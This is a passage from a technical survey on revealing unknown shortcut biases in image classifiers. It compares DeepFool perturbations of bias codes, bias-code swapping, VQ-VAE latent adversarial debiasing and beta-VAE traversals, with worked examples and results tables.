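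Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead draw the target class at random. Suppose they draw 2. The step of 1.6 units brings the scores for 7 and 2 both to 5, but the score for 1 is still 6, so the biased classifier predicts 1. Another 0.4 units raises the score for 2 to 6, and a small overshoot breaks the tie. The whole change is 2.0 units, two thirds longer than the shortest change that flips the classifier.

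This gives "smallest" two possible meanings. Vandenhirtz and colleagues describe the aim as stopping the biased classifier from predicting the correct class, which happens after 1.2 units in the example. They also describe sampling a target class, which the code reaches only after 2.0 units. They do not specify which condition ends the search or give a value for the overshoot. Both could affect how much change a viewer sees.

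### Applying DeepFool to the bias code

The random target departs from the original DeepFool algorithm, which the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists among the attacks that cannot aim at a chosen class. Adding a target requires only a small change. *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (2020) describes a version that moves towards the target class at every iteration instead of the nearest one. Random targets help in a search for unknown bias because the same green 7 can move towards several colours, not just the one with the closest boundary.

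Vandenhirtz and colleagues apply DeepFool only to the bias code z_b. The biased classifier takes no other input, so it supplies all the scores and weights that DeepFool needs. The decoder then receives the original signal code together with z_b + r, and the viewer compares the decoded picture with the reconstruction. Any difference between the two must come from the bias code, but it may not be a bias, since the bias code can still hold some of the signal.

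Vandenhirtz and colleagues also don't clamp the perturbed latent code. An attack on an image has to clamp pixel values that fall outside the range 0 to 1, but the numbers in a latent code have no fixed limits. However, the decoder has learned to decode only the kinds of code that the encoders produce, which the KL term of the VAE keeps fairly close to the origin. A small change is unlikely to move a code out of this region, although nothing in the procedure prevents it.

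Some results may be faint because of where the move ends. Vandenhirtz and colleagues say they want to turn bias-aligned images into neutral ones. The biased classifier alone determines the endpoint, and at the boundary between 7 and 2 it gives the two classes equal probability. A code that stops there need not decode to the typical blue of a 2. It may decode to a colour between green and blue, or to a green much like the original if the decoder responds weakly in that direction.

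### Swapping in another image's bias code

DisEnt, the method of Lee and colleagues, makes a much larger change by replacing an image's bias code with another image's.

Swapping began as a training technique. DisEnt has one encoder for the signal and one for the bias. After 10,000 training steps, it starts to shuffle the bias codes within each batch to create additional bias-conflicting examples. For example, the signal code of a green 7 may be paired with the bias code of a blue 2. The signal classifier is then trained to predict 7, and the bias classifier is trained to predict 2.

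On Colored MNIST with 1 per cent conflicting images, accuracy was 74.03 per cent without swapping. Swapping from the start lowered it to 72.29 per cent, while swapping after the delay raised it to 81.73 per cent. Lee and colleagues explain that the two codes are still too entangled early in training, so swapped codes act as noise.

Lee and colleagues train the decoder only after the encoders and classifiers, and its reconstruction loss does not change the encoders. The codes are therefore not trained to preserve the details of a picture, and they acknowledge that the results may be blurry. For Colored MNIST, they show a grid in which each row keeps the signal code of one digit and each column supplies a different bias code. They report that the colour changes along a row while the digit stays the same. Unlike a single pair of pictures, such a grid lets a viewer see which changes recur with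 every digit and which occur only once.

A second set of grids shows faces from a training set in which most of the women are young and most of the men are old. Age is the signal attribute and gender is the bias attribute. Only 96 of the 19,200 training images conflict with the bias. Lee and colleagues report that swapping the bias code changes the gender and keeps the age, and they highlight faces in which the age difference is obvious. They trained this decoder with an added adversarial loss, as in a GAN, to improve the pictures.

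Lee and colleagues also measured how swapping affects the two classifiers, each of which reads both codes joined together. On Colored MNIST, when the bias code came from another image, accuracy fell from 76.08 to 71.40 per cent for naming the digit and from 98.07 to 94.29 per cent for naming the colour. Each classifier therefore seems to rely mainly on its own code. This is weaker evidence about the pictures, because a classifier can ignore traces of shape in the bias code that a decoder would draw. On the faces, accuracy in naming the gender was 49.00 per cent before swapping and 51.60 per cent afterwards. Both figures are about what guessing would achieve, so their stability is little evidence of how well the codes are separated. Lee and colleagues write that complete separation remains difficult when conflicting images are scarce and the attributes are as closely correlated as age and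 gender.

The worked example with two classes shows how leftover signal can enter a swapped picture. If the other image is a blue 2 with the bias code (−1, −2), the swap moves the code by (−4, −3), a distance of 5 units, and the score falls from 8 to −16. This movement has a component of 4.8 units along w, three times the distance to the boundary, and another of 1.4 units at right angles to w (4.8² + 1.4² = 5²). The sideways component is (−1.12, 0.84), and it changes the biased classifier's score by 3 × (−1.12) + 4 × 0.84 = 0. But the decoder uses the whole code, so if traces of the 2's strokes lie in that direction, they can appear in the picture.

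The problem is worse with more than two dimensions. In Signal is Harder, the bias code for Colored MNIST has 100 dimensions. The classifier's choice among ten digits depends only on the differences between ten weight vectors, which span at most nine dimensions. A swap therefore replaces at least 91 dimensions that have no effect on the choice, while DeepFool's step stays within the nine or fewer that do.

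DeepFool can still change the digit if leftover shape information lies within those nine dimensions. Some of it might, because a digit's shape also predicts the label and the biased classifier may have learned to use whatever shape information its code contains. In that case, the short step limits how much the digit changes but doesn't prevent the change.

A compromise is to move the code along w as far as the swap does but leave out the sideways part. In the example, this leads to (0.12, −2.84), which has the same score as the swapped code, −16. However, the swapped code (−1, −2) comes from a real image, whereas the encoder may never have produced anything like (0.12, −2.84), and the decoder might draw it badly. Vandenhirtz and colleagues do not report any pictures from such longer steps.

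### What the pictures show

Vandenhirtz and colleagues compared swapping with their own perturbation, using the trained model from Signal is Harder for both. To select bias-aligned images, they used ones that both the biased and the unbiased classifier had labelled correctly. They drew a target class for each image, which they used as the target of the perturbation, and took the bias code for the swap from an image that the biased classifier had assigned to that class.

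On Colored MNIST, swapping altered the digits as well as the colours. Vandenhirtz and colleagues attribute this to leftover signal in the bias code, which fits the geometry of the example. Their own perturbation regularly changed the colour and kept the digit, but in some pictures it made no visible change.

The result for swapping differs from what Lee and colleagues reported, possibly because both techniques were tested on the same model. Sharing a model ensures that any differences come from the perturbation and not the training. But DisEnt trains its classifiers on swapped codes, and Signal is Harder does not. Signal is Harder also trains its decoder together with its encoders, so the reconstruction loss pushes the bias encoder to store stroke details that help rebuild the picture. Lee and colleagues prevent that loss from updating their encoders. The comparison is therefore a fair test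 of two ways to perturb this particular model, but it is a poor guide to how well the complete DisEnt method would do.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues write that their technique creates no artefacts and reveals the unknown attribute "unambiguously". Their evidence is a collection of pictures in an eleven-page workshop paper. They chose the images at random, across different random seeds and different shares of conflicting images, which is better than showing only the best cases. However, they report no score or user study. They also do not count how often the colour, the digit or neither changed, although this would have been easy on Colored MNIST, where both attributes are known. Without a count, "regularly" and "sometimes" could mean very different success rates.

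Readers of the paper also know that colour is the bias, which makes a slightly bluer green much easier to notice. A user study would have to show the pictures to people who had not been told what the bias was, and ask them what had changed.

Corrupted CIFAR-10 is a more serious difficulty. Vandenhirtz and colleagues show pictures for this dataset but decline to interpret them, because the signal and bias codes are not separated well enough for either swapping or small perturbations to work. Yet they recommend small perturbations for realistic cases, where the separation is imperfect. Swapping would also work if the codes were perfectly separated, and small perturbations do not help when the codes are badly entangled. The published pictures support the recommendation only for mild entanglement, and only for coloured digits.

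The two techniques also mislead in different ways. A swapped picture can suggest a bias that isn't there. If a picture shows no change, the step may have been too short, the decoder may be unable to draw the relevant feature, or the viewer may have missed a slight difference. A viewer can test a false suspicion against real images, but has nothing to test without a suspicion. This is a reason to accept somewhat larger changes than the minimum, at least in a first search. But a few pictures with no visible change do little harm if other images from the same dataset show the bias clearly, as they seem to have done for the coloured digits.

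### Later measurements of small changes

Several later papers question whether an explanation should aim for the smallest change. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that an adversarial change to the pixels can satisfy the common definition of a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change that alters the prediction. A decoder makes such results less likely but, as Zaher and colleagues argued, does not rule them out.

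Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, extend the objection to changes that a generative model keeps realistic. They imagine a photograph that a classifier places almost exactly between "smiling" and "serious". The smallest change that flips the classification may be a faint combination of unrelated details. A viewer would learn more from a clear change to only the mouth. They conclude that an explanation should change few properties, even if it changes them by more than the minimum.

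They tested four methods that generate counterfactual images with diffusion models: ACE, DiME, FastDiME and their own smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE). ACE penalises differences in pixel values and restores the original pixels in parts of the image. SCE also restricts the change to a few regions, but it searches with a smoothed copy of the classifier, so small local irregularities in the original classifier affect the result less.

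Three of their datasets contained a planted shortcut. In one, they added a mark resembling a copyright tag to celebrity portraits so that it correlated with smiling. Another, Square, consists of artificial images in which the brightness of the background correlates with that of a small square, which defines the class. In the third, a set of tissue images, all malignant samples came from one hospital and all benign samples from another. The table gives three percentages for the portraits and Square. The flip rate is the percentage of attempts that changed the classifier's answer. The confirmed share is the percentage of these flips that also changed the answer of a second network, trained to imitate the classifier from different starting weights; a low value suggests adversarial changes. The gain is the percentage of the classifier's errors that disappeared after a simulated user with perfect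 knowledge used the pictures to correct the training data.

| Method | Portraits with tag: flip rate | Portraits with tag: confirmed | Portraits with tag: gain | Square: flip rate | Square: confirmed | Square: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 37.8 | 3.4 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 3.0 | 31.9 | 28.4 | 9.3 |
| FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 8.25 | 24.0 | 36.7 | −3.3 |
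| SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 69.6 | 100.0 | 96.1 | 93.4 |

SCE had the largest gain on all three datasets, though it was only 22.0 per cent on the tissue images. On the portraits, DiME changed the classifier's answer in nearly nine in ten attempts, but only about one in eight of those flips also changed the second network's answer. All these methods use a generative model, so realistic decoding alone did not prevent adversarial changes. Bender and colleagues also found that ACE's successful flips could be hard to tell from the original images, the same problem as the invisible changes in Signal is Harder.

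A clear change to a few properties seems to be more useful than either a minimal change or an unrestricted one. When the researchers removed the parts of SCE that confine the change, the gain on Square fell from 93.4 to 68.7 per cent. Without the smoothed classifier, SCE flipped only 2 per cent of the images.

These figures, including the low gains, depend heavily on the set-up. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) retested some of the same methods on Square with four random seeds and a different protocol. DiME's gain was 69.1 per cent and FastDiME's was 66.3 per cent. ACE averaged 38.8 per cent, with a standard deviation just as large.

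The newer benchmark includes a method closer to the perturbation in Signal is Harder, a diffusion autoencoder (DAE) that edits an image by moving its latent code across the classifier's decision boundary at right angles. On Square, it scored 0.0 on every measure of explanation quality and produced no gain with any of the four seeds. Bender and colleagues write that methods of this kind often produce changes that are too weak to see or that mix several properties, such as hair colour and gender. Vandenhirtz and colleagues met the same trade-off on the coloured digits. But the DAE has no separate codes for signal and bias, and neither benchmark includes Signal is Harder, so the result casts doubt on the direction of the step but doesn't test their claim about artefacts.

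The 2026 paper proposes to move the code along one meaningful direction at a time. If v is such a direction, with length 1, the step that just reaches the boundary is

δ = −f(z) / (w · v).

In the worked example, suppose again that the first number controls colour and the second holds a trace of shape. Changing only the first number takes a step of −8/3, which is 2.67 units long, compared with 1.6 for the shortest step. The longer step changes only the colour, whereas the shortest step also changes the shape.

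The method, called DiDAE, moves the chosen component to the highest or lowest value found in a set of validation images, so it does not stop at the boundary either. It uses the formula only to check whether this move crosses the boundary. Bender and colleagues chose this rule because any fixed step factor was too weak for some images and pushed others beyond what the data support. The rule keeps the component within its observed range, although the complete code may still be an unusual combination of values.

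This requires directions that each correspond to a single property. DiDAE can derive them from labels for those properties or from unlabelled data. Nobody has those labels when the bias is unknown. The simplest version without labels uses the directions in which the codes vary most, but Bender and colleagues warn that these may not have a clear meaning.

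## Changing the latent code until the biased classifier is unsure

DeepFool moves a latent code to the boundary between two classes. Latent adversarial debiasing, which Darlow and colleagues proposed in 2020, moves it towards a point where the biased classifier gives every class equal probability. They wanted to create new training images more than explanations. If colour no longer predicts the digit in the decoded images, a second classifier trained on them has to learn the digit's shape. They also addressed the hardest case, in which the training set has no bias-conflicting images for a method like Learning from Failure to emphasise.

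### Collider bias

People photograph their dogs on walks and their cats on the sofa. Both animals spend time in both places, but a classifier trained on these photographs can tell dogs from cats by the background.

Suppose there are 1,000 cats and 1,000 dogs, with half of each indoors. Owners photograph 90 per cent of the outdoor dogs and indoor cats, but only 10 per cent of the indoor dogs and outdoor cats. The collection then contains 450 outdoor dogs, 50 indoor dogs, 450 indoor cats and 50 outdoor cats. Location predicts species correctly in 90 per cent of the photographs, even though the two are unrelated among the animals as a whole.

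Both the animal and the place influence whether someone takes a photograph, so whether a photograph is taken is a collider, meaning a variable that two others influence. Looking only at the animals that someone photographed can link these two otherwise independent causes. Darlow and colleagues call the result collider bias. Collecting more photographs in the same way would not remove it. If owners never photographed indoor dogs or outdoor cats, even a larger collection would contain no conflicting images.

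The label depends only on the animal, so the background can't contain more information about the label than the animal does. Darlow and colleagues argue that networks rely on the background because it is easier to compute, and they illustrate this with the one-pixel experiment.

### A code built from a fixed set of vectors

The method uses a vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), which *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017) introduced. An ordinary VAE can use any numbers in its code, but a VQ-VAE is limited to a codebook, a fixed number of vectors that it learns during training. The encoder turns an image into a grid of vectors, and the model replaces each one with the nearest codebook vector before passing the grid to the decoder.

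According to *Generative Models* (2026), training makes each codebook vector summarise a cluster of encoder outputs. Choosing the nearest vector is not differentiable, so training passes the decoder's gradient to the encoder unchanged. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) notes that this biases the encoder's gradient estimates but still works well.

Darlow and colleagues used 20 codebook vectors for the coloured digits and 2,056 for Corrupted CIFAR-10, each with 64 numbers. Their procedure has six steps:

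1. Train the VQ-VAE on the biased images.
2. Train a small classifier f, with one hidden layer of 100 units, to predict the label from the latent code.
3. For each training image, compute how the entropy of f's prediction changes with every number in the code.
4. Move the code in the direction that raises the entropy and replace its vectors with the nearest codebook vectors. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a set number of times.
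5. Decode the final code into a picture.
6. Train a larger network, a ResNet-20, on the decoded pictures with their original labels.

The small classifier f is trained with ordinary cross-entropy. This made a poor biased network in Learning from Failure, but the training set here has no conflicting images from which f could learn shape. However, shape predicts the label as well as colour does, so only f's tendency to learn easy features keeps it from using both.

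### Entropy as the target

The entropy of a prediction with class probabilities p_k is

H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k.

The entropy of a prediction is zero when one class has probability 1. With ten classes, it reaches its maximum of ln 10, about 2.30, when each has probability 0.1. A prediction with 0.99 on one class and the rest spread evenly has an entropy of 0.08. At the boundary where DeepFool stops, two classes can split nearly all of the probability equally, and the entropy is then only about ln 2, or 0.69.

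The entropy gradient is almost zero when the classifier is very confident. With two classes, let s = ln(p / (1 − p)) be the difference between their scores. The derivative of the entropy with respect to s is −s p(1 − p), which has size 0.045 at p = 0.99 and 0.0009 at p = 0.9999, about fifty times smaller. Plain gradient steps would therefore hardly change the images that f classifies most confidently, which are probably those with the clearest bias.

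Darlow and colleagues therefore standardise the gradient g separately for each image:

δ = α (g − mean(g)) / std(g).

If g is (0.003, 0.001, −0.001, −0.003) and α is 0.1, the step is about (0.13, 0.04, −0.04, −0.13). A gradient fifty times larger gives the same step. For a code of n numbers, the step's length is always α√n. Subtracting the mean changes the direction somewhat, but a small enough step still raises the entropy because the inner product of g and g − mean(g) can't be negative.

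The gradient shrinks near the maximum, which would normally shorten the steps, but standardising scales it back up to full length. The code can therefore keep moving after f has become unsure, and each further step may change the picture needlessly.

### Uncertainty compared with another class

When the latent code of a green 7 moves towards class 2, the decoder should draw the digit in blue, the usual colour of a 2. If every image moved towards class 2 turns blue, the viewer learns that colour matters and that f associates blue with 2. A code that leaves f unsure doesn't have to decode to any digit's usual colour, so the viewer may see the green disappear but can't tell from one picture what would have made f predict 2.

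For retraining, altering images until f is unsure has an advantage over altering them until f predicts a fixed target class. If fixed targets turned all the 7s blue and all the 2s green, colour would still predict the label perfectly. Choosing target classes at random would avoid this, as does using a colour that favours no class. But colour information may remain even when f is unsure. If every altered 7 kept a faint green tint that f could not use, a stronger network might still learn it.

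It is also easier to make f unsure by destroying the image than to make it predict another digit that way. The code has to contain something typical of a 2 for f to predict 2, but erasing whatever pointed to 7, including the strokes of the 7, may be enough to make f unsure. The search therefore needs some limit on how it can change the code.

### Why the codes have to snap to the codebook

In early experiments with ordinary autoencoders and VAEs, Darlow and colleagues found that the search needed a strong constraint. They do not report numbers or images from these experiments. Their explanation is that the codebook projects each change back onto the data manifold.

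In a codebook with the two vectors (0, 0) and (1, 0), a vector that moves from (0, 0) to (0.4, 0.1) snaps back, and the picture stays the same. If it moves to (0.6, 0.1), it becomes (1, 0). Without snapping, the decoder would receive (0.6, 0.1), which never occurred in training. Because of snapping, each position in the grid either keeps its vector or switches to another one. This should produce fewer of the faint differences that DeepFool produced in Signal is Harder, although a slightly larger step can suddenly alter a whole region.

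The codebook limits which vectors can appear in a code, but not how they are combined. Even a 4-by-4 grid with 20 possible vectors at each position allows 20¹⁶ codes, more than 10²⁰, while MNIST has only 60,000 training images. The decoder was trained on every vector, but it may not have been trained on most of the arrangements the search can reach.

### On-manifold adversarial examples

Darlow and colleagues compare their codebook with the generative models in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. That paper defines an on-manifold adversarial example as a changed image that the classifier gets wrong although its original label is still the most probable one under the true data distribution. A 5 redrawn as a 6 does not count. To find such images, the researchers encode an image as z and search for the change ζ that maximises the classifier's loss,

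L( f(dec(z + ζ)), y ), with no number in ζ larger than 0.3 in size.

They train a separate encoder and decoder for each class, so a decoder trained only on 8s should keep producing 8s. In their examples, an 8 loses its tail and a pullover loses its collar. One printed A came out irregular, which they attribute to the imperfect generative model.

Training a decoder on only one class would not work on fully biased data. If every training 7 is green, a decoder trained only on 7s never learns to produce a blue one. Darlow and colleagues' shared decoder learns blue from other digits, but it also learns their shapes, so it can alter the 7's strokes.

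What counts as staying on the manifold is also less clear when the training set is fully biased, because a blue 7 then has zero probability. The method is only useful if it can produce such pictures, so it has to leave the distribution of the training images. It depends on the decoder combining a colour and a shape that each appear in the training images, but never together.

The two methods also give the classifier different inputs. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, the classifier takes the decoded image, so a change to the latent code affects its output only if the image changes too. Darlow and colleagues' small classifier takes the code directly, so the search may make it unsure by changing details of the code that barely affect the image.

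### The lens of Minderer and colleagues

Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, alter images to make a shortcut less useful, but they do it with a trained network. In self-supervised learning, the labels come from the images themselves. For example, a network may have to recognise how far someone has rotated a photograph, and a watermark makes this too easy. The researchers place a second network, the lens L, in front of the first and train it to minimise

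L_adv + λ Σ ‖x − L(x)‖².

The first term rewards changes that make the rotation task harder. The second penalises differences from the original pixels, and λ sets the balance.

The lens is a U-Net, a network that compresses and rebuilds an image while skip connections carry fine detail past the compressed middle. It produces the altered image in a single pass and does not search a latent space for each image, although Darlow and colleagues describe this approach as an adversarial walk in the latent space of an autoencoder. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) also describes the lens as a U-Net and discusses adversarial autoencoders separately.

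The skip connections make it easy for the lens to copy whatever it doesn't need to change, so someone comparing its input and output mostly sees the changes it learned to make. A VQ-VAE, by contrast, redraws the whole picture from its code. But the pixel penalty is high when the lens changes the colour of a large area. Minderer and colleagues suggest that this is why one of their tasks still needed colour standardisation by hand. Darlow and colleagues' search has no pixel penalty against recolouring a large area, such as the background behind a digit.

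In a test on CIFAR-10, Minderer and colleagues added a small arrow that revealed the rotation. They trained a simple classifier to name the objects from the network's features. The lens learned to remove the arrow, and the classifier's accuracy was 76.8 per cent with the lens and 17.8 per cent without it, compared with 81.8 per cent on images without arrows.

### Results on fully biased training data

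Darlow and colleagues tested their method on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and two kinds of coloured MNIST. One has coloured strokes, as in Nam and colleagues' version. The other has white digits on coloured backgrounds and comes from *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2019). That paper's method, ReBias, trains a network to differ from a second one that uses only small patches of the image and therefore tends to learn colour or texture.

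The table shows percentage accuracy. In the first test, colours or corruptions are supposed to be independent of the class. In the second, they are constant, as in the original black-and-white MNIST. The figures for ReBias and Learning from Failure come from the papers that introduced those methods.

| Training images | Method | Conflicting images in training | Independent test | Constant test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
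| MNIST, coloured background | Latent adversarial debiasing | 0% | 98.82 | 95.35 |
| MNIST, coloured background | Ordinary training | 0% | 0.00 | 10.64 |
| MNIST, coloured background | ReBias | 0.1% | 22.7 | – |
| MNIST, coloured background | ReBias | 1% | 88.1 | – |
| MNIST, coloured strokes | Latent adversarial debiasing | 0% | 98.86 | 98.34 |
| MNIST, coloured strokes | Ordinary training | 0% | 0.01 | 9.90 |
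| MNIST, coloured strokes | Learning from Failure | 0.5% | 63.39 | – |
| MNIST, coloured strokes | Learning from Failure | 1% | 74.01 | – |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Latent adversarial debiasing | 0% | 39.93 | 51.89 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | 0% | 12.16 | 21.49 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Learning from Failure | 0.5% | 31.66 | – |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Learning from Failure | 1% | 41.37 | – |

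In their abstract, Darlow and colleagues claim gains of 76.12, 35.47 and 8.27 points over the state of the art. These are the differences from ReBias with 0.1 per cent conflicting images and from Learning from Failure with 0.5 per cent. They acknowledge that the methods are not directly comparable, since the others need some conflicting images. Their method had the harder training data, so the mismatch does not give it an advantage. But the size of each gain depends on which result they compare with. Against ReBias with 1 per cent conflicting images, the gain on coloured backgrounds would be about 11 points. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, Learning from Failure with 1 per cent is slightly ahead, although the gap of 1.44 points is smaller than the standard deviation of its own result, 2.34 points.

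The networks differ too. On coloured strokes, Nam and colleagues used a simple network with three hidden layers, whereas Darlow and colleagues used a ResNet-20 and randomly rotated, scaled and sheared the digits during training. ReBias is also a weak comparison when conflicting images are less rare. When 1 per cent of the images conflicted with the bias, Bahng and colleagues measured 89.1 per cent for ordinary training, one point above ReBias. A reproduction, *RC2020 Report* (2021), also found that ordinary training did better when between 90 and 99 per cent of the images matched the bias.

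The most reliable comparison is with ordinary training on the same dataset, because only the training pictures differ. On the coloured digits, ordinary training produced a useless classifier, while the method came close to normal MNIST accuracy. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the method raised accuracy by about 28 points, but the result is half of the 80 per cent that Nam and colleagues measured after training on unbiased data.

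### The zero per cent of ordinary training

When colour is independent of digit in the test set, a classifier that uses only colour should score about 10 per cent, and Bahng and colleagues measured this for a network that could use only colour. An accuracy of 0.00 per cent suggests that no test image had the colour that matches its digit.

The construction of the dataset suggests a possible reason. Bahng and colleagues' procedure gives a digit its usual colour with probability ρ and one of the other nine colours otherwise, so the unbiased setting is ρ = 0.1. If ρ were set to 0 for the test set, every digit would have a colour usually given to a different digit, and a classifier that relied on colour would score zero. Darlow and colleagues used this code for the coloured backgrounds, but they describe the test colours as sampled independently, and nothing in their paper confirms this explanation.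 The 0.01 per cent on coloured strokes would need a similar explanation.

Such a mistake would not explain the method's success, because a test set without matching colours is no easier for a classifier that relies on shape. It would lower the score of ordinary training by about ten points, but it would hardly affect the comparison on coloured strokes, because Learning from Failure scored almost the same on conflicting images alone (63.49 per cent) as on the balanced test set.

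On Corrupted CIFAR-10, ordinary training scored 12.16 per cent, about what we would expect if the test images' corruptions were independent of their classes. If that test set also lacked matching images, the fair comparison would be with Learning from Failure's accuracy on conflicting images, and the two methods would be level. Learning from Failure scored 39.55 per cent on those images when they made up 1 per cent of the training set.

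### The decoded pictures

Darlow and colleagues show examples from all three datasets. With coloured backgrounds, the colours change and the digits keep almost exactly the same shape. With coloured strokes, some digits start to deform, most clearly the nines. The researchers explain that a coloured background is largely independent of the digit's shape, while a coloured stroke always occurs together with it. The Corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures are blurry, and the researchers conclude that the method needs a better encoder and decoder.

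A viewer who didn't know the bias would probably find it in the first set. In the second, a bent nine might suggest that the classifier relies on some detail of the loop. The third set is even harder, because blur can come from the decoder or from the image corruptions that are the bias attribute. Some of these corruptions, such as pixelation, also destroy information that the decoder cannot restore.

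The published examples show each altered image beside the original, not beside the original's reconstruction, so blur from the VQ-VAE is mixed in with the changes. Darlow and colleagues also do not report accuracy for a classifier trained on plain reconstructions, so some of the gain on Corrupted CIFAR-10 could come from the VQ-VAE smoothing away parts of the corruptions. This is unlikely for the coloured digits, because a usable reconstruction would keep the colour.

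### How many steps to take

Darlow and colleagues took 20 steps for coloured backgrounds and 7 for coloured strokes, both with α = 0.1, and 4 steps with α = 0.07 for Corrupted CIFAR-10. If all steps went in the same direction, and ignoring the snapping, a typical number in the code would move by 2.0, 0.7 and 0.28 respectively. The search is shortest where bias and signal are hardest to separate, though the scales of the three latent spaces may differ. Someone looking for an unknown bias doesn't know how hard it is to separate from the signal.

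They chose these values with a brief search and cross-validation, but do not say whether the validation images were biased. If they were, the choice would be unreliable, because a classifier that relies on colour scores almost perfectly on fully biased images, and validation accuracy would therefore favour taking no steps. Unbiased validation images would solve this, but collecting them requires knowing the bias. For this reason, Vandenhirtz and colleagues refuse to tune their method and encourage others to do the same.

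Measuring entropy requires no bias labels, so one could stop changing an image's latent code when the entropy of the classifier's prediction reaches, say, 2.0. One could then check whether a second small classifier, trained from different starting weights, has also become unsure. This would replace a number of steps with an entropy threshold, which has the same meaning for every dataset with ten classes. But one still couldn't tell whether the search had removed colour alone or colour and shape together.

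It may be better to show a viewer results from several settings than to choose one. Minderer and colleagues trained lenses with several values of λ and compared the results side by side. In one photograph of an animal, the lens with the strongest pixel penalty changed only the eyes and nose, and the legs changed only with a weaker penalty. They interpreted this order as a ranking of the features the network prefers. Pictures decoded after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps could serve the same purpose, though the first visible change might also be the one the decoder renders most easily.

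### Accuracy after retraining and what a viewer can see

The second classifier's accuracy shows that the altered pictures made the shortcut less useful for training, but not that a person could name the shortcut by looking at them. The two coloured MNIST sets gave almost identical accuracies, 98.82 and 98.86 per cent, although the digits kept their shape in one and began to deform in the other. A network can learn to ignore a bent stroke if it has thousands of other examples of the same digit, while a viewer with a handful of pictures has to consider the stroke as a possible bias.

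The gap is clearer on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where accuracy more than tripled while the pictures stayed blurry. Darlow and colleagues did not ask anyone to identify a bias from their pictures, so their experiments test the method only as a way to create training data.

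## Searching the latent space for directions that carry the bias

When a method perturbs each image separately, the viewer has to work out what the changes have in common. Other methods look for one direction in the latent space that matters for a whole dataset or classifier. The decoder then produces a latent traversal, a series of images made as the latent code moves step by step in that direction. If the direction encodes colour, a red 7 gradually turns blue, and so do a red 2 and a red 5. Seeing several steps makes a faint change easier to notice, and seeing several images makes it easier to dismiss a change that appears in only one.

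### Ranking the dimensions of a beta-VAE

Müller and colleagues use the individual dimensions of a VAE's latent space as their directions. They start from labelled images and don't need a classifier to explain. They train a beta-VAE, a VAE whose KL term has a weight β above 1, without using the labels. They then encode each image as its mean code and score each dimension by how well it separates the classes.

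One score uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount by which the values in one distribution must shift to turn it into another. Müller and colleagues compute this distance between a dimension's values in every pair of classes and take the largest as the score. If the values have the same spread in three classes but means of −1, 0.5 and 2, the distances are 1.5, 1.5 and 3, so the score is 3.

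For the other score, they freeze the encoder and train a linear layer to predict the class from the code. The predictiveness of dimension z_j is

pred(z_j) = Σ_c |θ_jc|,

where θ_jc is the layer's weight from dimension j to class c.

Rescaling a dimension affects the two scores in opposite ways. Doubling its values doubles the Wasserstein distance but halves the weight the linear layer needs for the same effect. Müller and colleagues choose the number of dimensions and β so that every dimension has a variance close to that of the standard normal distribution, which keeps the scales comparable.

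For each of the best-scoring dimensions, Müller and colleagues decode a traversal, which varies that dimension from its lowest to its highest value in the dataset and leaves the rest of the code unchanged. A person looks at the decoded images and decides whether the dimension holds a shortcut or a valid feature. The person can check this against the real images with the lowest and highest values. The researchers consider this human judge necessary because a statistic cannot show whether a correlation belongs to the task. They make the same point about Chroma-VAE, which separates the shortcut automatically.

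### Six datasets and a new shortcut in lemons

The researchers tried the method on five image datasets and on ASVspoof, which contains genuine and faked speech recordings that they turned into pictures of sound called spectrograms. They encoded each lemon photograph as 10 numbers and each image in the other datasets as 32. The table gives the rank of the dimension in which they found the shortcut.

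| Dataset | Task | Shortcut found | β | Rank by Wasserstein distance | Rank by predictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | group of digits | colour | 2.5 | 1 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | infected or not | patient's position | 1.5 | 1 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| Lemon Quality | good, bad or no lemon | zoom level | 3 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | land bird or water bird | background | 1.75 | 2 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
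| ASVspoof | genuine or faked speech | silence at the start | 1.25 | 2 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| CelebA | hair colour | gender | 10 | 3 of 32 | 3 of 32 |

The shortcut was always among the top three dimensions on both lists, so Müller and colleagues conclude that a judge has to review only three traversals. In their Colored MNIST, 99.5 per cent of the digits have the colour of their group, so any dimension that encodes colour must separate the groups well, which makes the high ranks less surprising. It is harder to ensure that the VAE gives the bias attribute its own dimension and that a person recognises it.

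The lemons are the best evidence for the second requirement, because nobody seems to have described that shortcut before. Moving the dimension from −3.75 to 3.64 changed how far the decoded lemon appeared to be from the camera. The real images showed the same pattern. Among the 27 photographs at each extreme, the bad lemons were mostly close-ups and the good ones mostly distant shots. The researchers knew what to look for in the other five datasets. They report no trial with judges who did not know the shortcut. They also report no test on a dataset without a shortcut, which would show how often a judge suspects a harmless dimension.

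The comparison with heatmaps used an ordinary convolutional network. For bad lemons, the heatmaps highlighted brown patches on the fruit, which are a valid feature. For good lemons, they mostly highlighted the background, which hints at the zoom shortcut but doesn't identify it. On CelebA, they highlighted hair, foreheads and eyes. All of these differ between the men and women in the portraits, but a viewer would more likely see them as sensible regions for judging hair colour.

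One advantage of the heatmaps is that they describe a trained classifier, while a beta-VAE traversal shows only that zoom and quality go together in the photographs. The predictiveness score does come from a classifier, but it is a linear layer that the researchers added, and it takes the VAE's codes as input. A network trained on the pixels might rely on the brown patches alone. This difference hardly matters when cleaning a dataset, since any strong correlation deserves attention.

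### Why one dimension can hold two properties

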